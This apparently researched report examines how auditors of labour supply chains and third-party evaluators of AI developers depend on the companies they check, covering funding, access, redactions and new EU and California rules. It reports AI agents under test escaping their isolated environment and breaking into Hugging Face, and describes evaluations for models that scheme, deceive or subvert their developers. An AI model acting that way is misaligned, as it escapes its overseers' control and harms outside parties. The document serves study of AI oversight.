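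Electronics companies founded the Responsible Business Alliance in 2004, and its members now include retailers, carmakers and toy companies, according to its page *Who is the RBA?* Its *Membership Compliance Program* (2021) states that members "defined and approved" the requirements for membership. Staff of member companies sit on its board. Executives from member companies also advise on its priorities, according to the *Message from the CEO* in its 2022 report.

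The line between buyer and supplier is less clear here than in clothing. Foxconn sells to Apple and buys from smaller factories, and RBA audits cover members' own sites as well as their suppliers', according to Bureau Veritas' *BVCPS offers Responsible Business Alliance RBA audit*. A manufacturer can therefore help write the code that auditors apply to its own plants. Its customers also have votes and may want a stricter code, but they may be reluctant to include rules about how they place orders.

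The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) has some protection against lenient auditors. Outside firms carry out its on-site audits, but RBA staff choose the firm, set the scope and price, and schedule the visit, according to its *VAP Definitions V5*. Factories therefore cannot pick a lenient auditor, which was the problem that made Gujarat's old system so unreliable.

The limits on publication are a bigger weakness. Under the same rules, the audited company lists who may receive its report, and it can list only RBA members. A factory may show a bad report to a customer that insists on seeing it, but workers, journalists and the public have no right to see it. As at INPO, secrecy may make managers more open with inspectors, but many electronics factories operate where government labour inspection is weak.

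The RBA also runs the Responsible Minerals Initiative, which covers metals such as tin, tantalum, tungsten, gold and cobalt. Its auditors focus on smelters and refiners, because there are far fewer of them than mines and because a metal's origin is very hard to trace once a smelter has mixed ore from several places. The initiative publishes a list of smelters that meet its standard, so buyers can tell their suppliers to avoid the rest.

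A smelter audit depends heavily on records from further up the chain. If a trader has falsely labelled ore from a mine controlled by an armed group, an auditor at the smelter may find the paperwork in order. Buyers want to know about conflict minerals before a journalist or a customs officer does, but a finding that traced the ore to the mine could force them to replace a metal supplier at short notice. The Responsible Business Alliance says in its *RBA 2024 Annual Report* that it focused significantly that year on changing the initiative's structure and standards.

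### Electronics Watch and public buyers

Electronics Watch monitors electronics supply chains on behalf of public buyers, such as universities and city governments, which buy large numbers of computers. Its *Who we are* page calls it "industry-independent". Seven European campaign groups, including SOMO, planned the organisation, which launched in 2015. SOMO's *Electronics Watch aims to improve labour conditions in the electronics-industry* promised NGOs and unions from producing countries, public buyers and experts an equal say in running it.

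Electronics Watch says its board has 15 trustees, drawn from public buyers, subject experts, and representatives of workers, including its own monitoring partners. A larger Advisory Group of public buyers and workers' rights advocates elects them. Five trustees joined in 2025, three from public buyers in Australia, Sweden and Catalonia, and two representing workers in the Philippines and Taiwan (Electronics Watch, 2025).

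Electronics companies have no seats at Electronics Watch, but public buyers do. In ISO/IEC's terms, a check that buyers control is closer to a second-party audit than a third-party one, as it is when Apple controls the check. Public buyers have different incentives from Apple, though. A university does not sell laptops, so a factory scandal harms it far less than it harms the brand. A finding may still create work and expense for the university's purchasing department, and public tenders that reward the lowest price can add to the pressure on wages. Electronics Watch may therefore share some of the brands' reluctance to examine purchasing terms.

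The monitoring partners, the local groups that investigate factories, also have seats on the board. They know the workers and the region, but they have an interest in how much monitoring Electronics Watch pays for and in how it judges their work. This conflict of interest is smaller than the one Electronics Watch avoids by excluding the industry.

Public buyers share the cost of Electronics Watch's monitoring, according to NWUPC's *Who are Electronics Watch?*, a page from a purchasing group for British universities. As at the WRC, customers provide both the money and the leverage, since their contracts can require suppliers to meet labour standards and disclose factory locations. A single university is a small customer for a large computer company, so this works best when many buy together. When another purchasing group for British universities joined Electronics Watch in 2021, SUPC (2021)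 listed access to "affiliate-only monitoring reports" among the benefits. Keeping a report private may protect workers who spoke to the monitors, but it also prevents the public from seeing all of Electronics Watch's findings.

The RBA and Electronics Watch would probably find different things in the same factory. RBA auditors can walk through the dormitories and ask managers for payroll records, which may make faked time sheets easier to detect. Electronics Watch's partners can talk to workers away from the site, over a longer period, without a manager knowing who took part. Migrant workers who have paid illegal recruitment fees may admit it only in those conversations.

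### Scoring the companies that label data for AI

AI developers also buy labour through suppliers. Data-labelling companies and online platforms hire people to tag images, compare chatbots' answers or sort violent text, and developers use the results to train their models. In 2021 and 2022, Sama employees in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour for Sama. An inspector could have found the low pay from payslips alone, but would also have needed the contract to judge whether the buyer's price or the supplier's choices were to blame.

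Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores digital labour platforms out of ten, with up to two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. The first point is for meeting a basic threshold and the second is for meeting a harder one, but a platform cannot earn the second without the first. For pay, the basic threshold is typically the local minimum wage and the harder one is a living wage.

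Fairwork takes no money from the platforms it scores and gives them no vote. Its supporters have included research funders and the German development ministry. Its researchers study public documents, interview workers and ask managers for evidence. They can publish a score even if the platform refuses to cooperate.

Refusing to cooperate can lower a platform's score, however, because Fairwork awards a point only if it has enough evidence for it. Suppose two platforms each meet six of the ten thresholds. One shows the researchers its contracts and complaints records and scores six. The other ignores their emails, and they can confirm only three points from interviews and public documents. It scores three, which matches the evidence the researchers have but understates how well the platform treats workers.

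This rule resembles the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI auditors. It gives platforms a reason to cooperate without giving them any control over the result. Managers who cooperate can also gain a point by changing a policy before Fairwork publishes. This can benefit workers quickly, although a new policy on paper may not change how supervisors behave.

Fairwork has also developed standards for AI supply chains and used them to study Sama. Researchers need more access to study a single employer in detail than to score a public platform, because they cannot simply sign up for the work. Companies that expect to do badly may refuse to take part, so those that agree may treat their workers better than most. Fairwork's ban on company money does not correct for this, and a ban on company votes would not either.

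### What EU law asks of schemes and verifiers

The EU's due-diligence directive requires very large companies to look for human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains and deal with them. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the law, which now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in annual turnover, with separate tests for foreign companies and franchisors. National rules will apply from 26 July 2029.

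A company may use an industry scheme to help it comply, but it must first assess whether the scheme is appropriate and then monitor whether the scheme's measures work. The amended directive (European Union, 2026) defines such schemes broadly enough to include one that an industry association runs alone. It does not require unions on the board or forbid companies from governing and funding the scheme, so both the Accord and the RBA could qualify.

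The rules for independent verifiers are much stricter. A verifier must be objective, "completely independent from the company", and free from conflicts of interest and from direct or indirect outside influence. It must also have relevant experience and be accountable for the quality of its work.

These two sets of rules are difficult to reconcile, because the directive also allows an industry scheme to act as the independent verifier. It is hard to see how a scheme can be completely independent of a brand that pays it dues and sits on its board. A strict supervisor might accept the scheme's help in gathering information but not its verification, while a more lenient one might decide that one seat out of 15 gives the brand no real control. The directive sets no limit on how many seats a brand may hold and has no rule on whether a supplier may pay its verifier.

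The 2026 changes also give buyers more reason to rely on shared schemes. A company making a detailed assessment may now ask a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get that information elsewhere, and a scheme that has already inspected the factory is an obvious source. The company must reassess its measures only every five years, unless circumstances change significantly or it has reason to doubt the measures.

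Under the amended law, companies that used schemes or verifiers "may nevertheless be held liable" under national law, though the amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on when a company is liable. National supervisors can investigate companies themselves, and the maximum fine will be 3% of worldwide turnover. Buyers therefore have some reason to want accurate inspections, since a flattering certificate may not help them in court.

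The directive also addresses buyers' habit of leaving after a bad report. A company must try other remedies first and suspend a supplier only as a last resort. It need not suspend the supplier if that would probably cause manifestly worse harm, and it will not face a penalty merely for staying while a repair plan has a reasonable chance of success. Workers may be more willing to talk to inspectors if they know that a bad report need not make the buyer leave. Buyers are also expected to change their own purchasing practices where necessary, so a scheme that inspects only factories cannot provide all the evidence a buyer needs.

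The European Commission has not yet explained how companies should judge schemes and verifiers. On 12 June 2026 it opened a consultation that asked about their independence, competence, governance and accountability, and about where existing schemes fall short, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). It plans to adopt guidelines in early 2027. These will not be binding, and the directive has no procedure for the Commission to approve particular schemes, so each company will have to justify relying on a scheme to its national supervisor.

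## How evaluators of AI developers are tied to the developers

The best-known third-party evaluators of AI models are not membership bodies, so developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no vote in how they are run. The developers' power over them comes mainly from controlling access to unreleased models. Some evaluators also take money from developers, while others refuse money but accept free computing power.

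### METR's donors and its free computing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Donors provide nearly all its income. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, helped raise about $17 million for it, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Other supporters include charitable foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

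In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC (2026) reported. None of this money comes from AI companies, whose funding METR says it has never accepted. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?* This second rule matters because a donor whose wealth consists of shares in a developer might not welcome a report that lowers their value.

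METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and price the use of their models, so METR gets to use the models for free. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has acknowledged that the free tokens and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. Auditors feel this pressure because they want the developers to keep working with them.

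An evaluator that takes no fee can therefore still lose future access by reporting honestly, and no donor can replace that access. The earlier model of an auditor deciding whether to soften a finding applies to METR if $V$ is the value of this access instead of the value of the client.

METR's evaluation record shows how much it depends on developers' permission. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR has not published a comparable report on an American model without its developer's involvement.

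The contracts have also given developers power over publication. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because the work consisted of informal pilots and research under non-disclosure agreements. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers might need to check such a post for secrets, but the approval also involved communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

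METR had more freedom in a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

METR has also published findings unfavourable to a developer. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so evaluators do not always lose access when they criticise a developer. But criticising a company's argument is less damaging to the company than revealing an accident, and one case cannot show what, if anything, METR has left out of other reports.

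Evaluators are also tied to developers by staff who move between them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In a forum post as elizabethbarnes, she wrote that METR has to compete directly with AI developers for staff. People who understand how developers train models have mostly learned it by working for one. When they join an evaluator, they bring useful knowledge, and perhaps also friendships at the developer or shares in it.

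### Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or scheme against their developers. It says its early work included a contract with the UK AI Security Institute to develop tests for deception. It also tried to break the safeguards on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model. It did some consulting on deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. By July 2026 it was assessing GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

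Advising a developer on safety is hard to separate from later assessing its safety. An evaluator with Type A status under ISO/IEC 17020 could not do both. But few people understand deception in AI models well enough to do either job, so a strict ban on doing both would probably deprive developers of useful advice or evaluators of experienced staff.

Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. OpenAI named Transluce as one of four outside assessors in November 2026, but Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones.

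Goodfire is a for-profit interpretability company, meaning it studies the inner workings of models. Its ties are the most complicated of the three. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in a 2025 funding round, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's rival, OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

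Refusing such a large sum counts in Goodfire's favour. But an evaluator that a developer might want to buy could lose a sale, as well as next year's fee, by giving an unfavourable report. If such a report ended a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a later $5 billion sale, it would cost Goodfire's owners an expected $50 million. However, a buyer might value a reputation for candour.

### Accenture's Faculty

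In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's staff would work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and gave its urgency as the reason, but said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) drew attention to this admission in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

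Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That does not mean Accenture will receive $1 billion in fees. But Accenture will need to keep its clients to recover its investment, as in DeAngelo's argument about start-up costs, and it will have few developers to choose from.

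Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. When NPR asked both companies about this conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's business with companies that use Claude. The Fair Labor Association limits monitors' other business with the companies they check, and a similar rule for AI evaluators would need to cover partnerships as well as sales.

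One advantage Accenture has over a small non-profit is its size. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic. By DeAngelo's argument, the risk of losing those other clients also gives Accenture a reason to evaluate AI honestly, provided they care whether it does. But the managers at Faculty who run the Anthropic project may still depend on it far more than Accenture does.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

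In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which it accepts no compensation, and CNBC reported that OpenAI had not paid METR for it.

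The investigators did their computing with about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which cites TIME for their being free. METR's description of its funding confirms that it uses free tokens but gives no total. The reported sum equals about 3% of METR's contributions in 2024, or less than 1% of its new commitments. METR could probably have paid for the credits, which would have removed this part of its tie to OpenAI.

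The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, and a version of the same model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that its answers were deliberately false. Paying would not have solved this problem. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's system read its records.

The investigators needed a model's help because they had little time. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up with six, over three visits. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. To read them all, three people working eight hours on each of those six days would each have had to read about eight messages a minute. They acknowledged in their report that the AI agents to which they delegated the analysis had much worse judgment than human researchers.

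OpenAI's records were incomplete at first. The researchers noticed gaps and received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, according to Reuters. The gaps could have been an honest mistake, since the company was still working out what had happened. But an evaluator that finished in the original two days would have based its findings on less evidence.

OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

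This is unusually direct evidence of how evaluators' dependence on developers for access can affect their reports. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone, because the investigators already worried that they and other evaluators would lose access. Their worry may have served the public, if a harsher report would have led developers to stop allowing investigations. But readers cannot tell how much harsher the report would have been without that worry.

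### The fight over editorial control

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. At the end of the month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which includes a commitment to outside evaluation without details of how it should work.

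Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The companies then had to turn their promises into contracts. Two anonymous sources familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Both companies disputed parts of the account.

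Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said in October that it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Four months before that statement, OpenAI had held a right of approval over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

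The companies were seriously worried about trade secrets, because an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival, deliberately or not. The same details may be essential for judging risk. For example, an evaluator might find that a new training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes. The developer could reasonably call the method a trade secret, but the evaluator could not explain the danger in a report without describing the method.

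One proposal was for developers' employees to watch the embedded teams at work. This might prevent leaks, but it could discourage staff from speaking openly, as a plant manager probably did by standing outside the door while auditors interviewed workers in Honduras. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. That would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

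Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She argued that without common standards, developers can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there by invitation.

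Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

Neither of Anthropic's two best-known evaluators clearly satisfies every part of this definition. Anthropic pays Accenture, although Accenture could survive without the money. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission to use its systems. Any embedded evaluator will have some operational dependence on the developer, so the definition makes more sense as a limit on how much a developer can harm an evaluator by ending the relationship.

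Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third adds employee-level access, which only METR has so far.

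SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom afterwards. This makes sense as a trial of whether SecureBio can keep secrets, but it creates an awkward incentive, because SecureBio must satisfy Anthropic with this review before it can publish the next one without permission.

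METR's team can see almost everything that Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It said it would generally try to share them after an internal review if an assessment required them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects work separately from the team and cannot see its work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and may also protect the team's judgement from METR's other interests.

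Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, but it cannot veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, provided it does not reveal what they hid, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. If they disagree about whether a passage belongs in a category, METR can mainly respond by criticizing Anthropic publicly. The Bangladesh Accord sent disputes to binding arbitration. An arbitrator whom both sides trusted could read a disputed passage in private and decide whether it belongs in a category.

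Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access also means an employee-level volume of documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. Six people who can open any file may still miss the important one, and any omission would look like the result of too little time rather than a lack of independence.

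### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had worked for evaluators, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the three fired employees had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

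The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR", but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

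Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. The three dismissed researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

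OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to elaborate, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

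Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute, though an employer has good reasons not to publish details of an investigation that concerns trade secrets. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to help an evaluator might sincerely think a document is safe to share while the company disagrees.

The dismissals can affect evaluations whichever account is right. An OpenAI employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot know what is safe to tell METR, and may decide to say nothing. In DeAngelo's terms, this silence lowers the chance that the evaluator discovers a problem, even if it would report any problem it found. A written rule on what employees may share, with a safe way to ask before sharing, would reduce the damage. METR's own remedy, proposed on 14 October, was for developers to allow private interviews with staff.

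### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Depending on the task, the assessors would receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo would place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo divided the question into four claims:

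- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR would study OpenAI's largest training run so far that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It could set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The two also had a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

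OpenAI said Goodfire's work would mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who would use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire would also publish some of what it learned. In ISO/IEC's terms, the work may be closer to a first-party audit than a third-party one.

The agreements with METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI each placed six people inside a developer, but on different terms:

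| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three kinds of information off limits | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI selects whom Apollo can talk to |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
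| Reply to redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports but needs confirmation for what it learns only from staff |

Under the last restriction, which could matter a lot, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from the system's logs, it can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

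There is a reasonable case for the rule, since the engineer may be mistaken and a formal attestation makes the company responsible for the truth of what it says. But asking for one may reveal to OpenAI what the engineer said. Since OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can talk to, it might easily work out who said it.

OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information but not because a finding is unfavourable. When a sentence is both confidential and unfavourable, an outsider cannot easily tell why it was redacted. Apollo therefore needs to be able to exercise its right to describe the effect of redactions in practice. A reader would learn much more from "we cannot show the evidence for our second conclusion" than from an unexplained redaction.

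### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the value of their investigations, given that OpenAI had allowed them voluntarily. But he argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz worried that the company was retreating from that stronger commitment and hoped that the pilot would lead to it.

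Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose the staff they spoke to. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not allow this. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

A developer has legitimate reasons to check who enters its offices and handles its most dangerous models. Letting OpenAI reject members of an evaluator's staff may do little harm if it can do so only for a specific security problem. But if it can reject them without explanation, the evaluator may hesitate to send the colleague who asked the most difficult questions last time.

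OpenAI can also point to progress. In its account of its external testing, it says it has supported outside evaluations of early models since GPT-4. Most of those evaluations examined models shortly before release, whereas the new agreements cover training and internal use, when many of the mistakes behind the Hugging Face attack could have happened. A narrow investigation of one large training run may reveal more than a broad investigation of the finished model that lasts only a few days.

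The four months are probably enough to learn whether Apollo's restrictions are mostly formal. Readers can check how many pieces of evidence OpenAI redacted, how many attestations it declined, and whether Apollo says either changed a conclusion, but they won't be able to see which questions nobody asked.

### AEF-1 and limits on dependence

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluations. It includes questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions under which the evaluator worked. Readers can learn things from the answers that the results alone would not show.

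SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, though the two had agreed on five. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit the shorter period. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often receive just 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

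Disclosing that a test was short doesn't give the evaluator more time, but it helps readers judge the result. A reader who learns that SecureBio had 4 of the recommended 20 days can sensibly treat a finding of no danger as weak evidence. Disclosing a conflict of interest is less useful because readers may not know how to correct for it.

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* adds safeguards from other kinds of auditing. Besides disclosure, these include cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client.

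*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) explains how staff movement between AI companies and evaluators can create conflicts of interest. People who leave an AI company may keep shares they cannot sell for some time, so an evaluator who used to work there may profit if the company does well. An evaluator may also hope for a job at the company later. A cooling-off period reduces both problems, but a long one would make it even harder for a small field to find staff. Keeping a former OpenAI employee off evaluations of OpenAI for two years, while letting them test Anthropic's models, would make staffing less difficult than barring them from all evaluations.

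A limit on revenue has a simple consequence in an industry with few clients. If $n$ developers each provide at most a share $s$ of an evaluator's income, all of them together can provide at most

$$n \times s$$

Six companies signed the White House Accord. If each could supply at most 10% of an evaluator's income, an evaluator with all six as clients would have to find at least 40% elsewhere. If a developer's contract prevented the evaluator from working for any other developer, it would have to find at least 90% elsewhere. The limit therefore conflicts with having evaluators work for one developer at a time, unless donors, governments or clients outside AI development supply most of their income.

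A revenue limit would also miss free computing unless the rules counted it at its market price, and it would not address evaluators' dependence on developers for access. METR would meet the limit because it gets none of its revenue from developers, yet its own staff describe soft pressure to stay on good terms with them. To reduce that pressure, developers could commit in advance to a fixed period of access that they cannot shorten because of an unfavourable report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks that changing the balance of power will require laws that mandate evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

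### Bodies that developers do join

The Frontier Model Forum is the main safety body with AI developers as members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The members fund and govern it. It supports safety research, helps members share information and publishes guidance on managing risks. It does not inspect its members or grade their models, so it is not an audit body and has no findings for them to soften. Its guidance could still influence what evaluators look for, as the American Petroleum Institute's standards influenced drilling regulation.

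MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies, academics and others, tests AI products. For its AILuminate benchmark, it sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and gives the chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. People from the industry help write the benchmark and sit on the consortium's board alongside academics, so members have a say in the test used to grade their own products.

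That influence mainly affects the standard. The grade depends partly on how a chatbot compares with a set of reference models, so a good grade shows that the chatbot does well by the field's standards, which might be too low. AILuminate measures how a chatbot answers dangerous requests, and it was not built to discover whether a developer's agents have escaped from a test or whether the developer's staff ignored a warning.

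The AI Evaluator Forum is a better candidate for an association without developers, because it brings together organisations that evaluate AI rather than companies that build the leading models. But even a strict rule barring developers from membership would cover only the Forum, not evaluators' other ties to developers. For example, Transluce, whose head of governance chairs the Forum, still needs OpenAI's approval for the models and researchers it can use.

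An association could do more by helping its members bargain together. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can now approach another, and Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". If most qualified evaluators insisted on at least 20 business days to test a model, or refused to let a communications team approve their reports, a developer would find it harder to replace an evaluator that objected. Antitrust law might limit such an agreement, as it limited Responsible Care. A developer could also still release its model without outside evaluation.

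## Laws and proposals on who selects and pays AI auditors

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic reached with evaluators in late 2026 are private contracts, which the companies can decline to renew. Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for AI auditors, and on 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1405, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, despite that headline, and a developer that wants one can still choose and pay the auditor.

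### A registry and a credential

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires.

California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so auditors who check whether a developer does so would probably have to register. Evaluators who test whether a model can help someone make a weapon might not have to register, whatever their ties to the developer, if no state law requires the developer to run that test.

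SB 813 adds a voluntary credential. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

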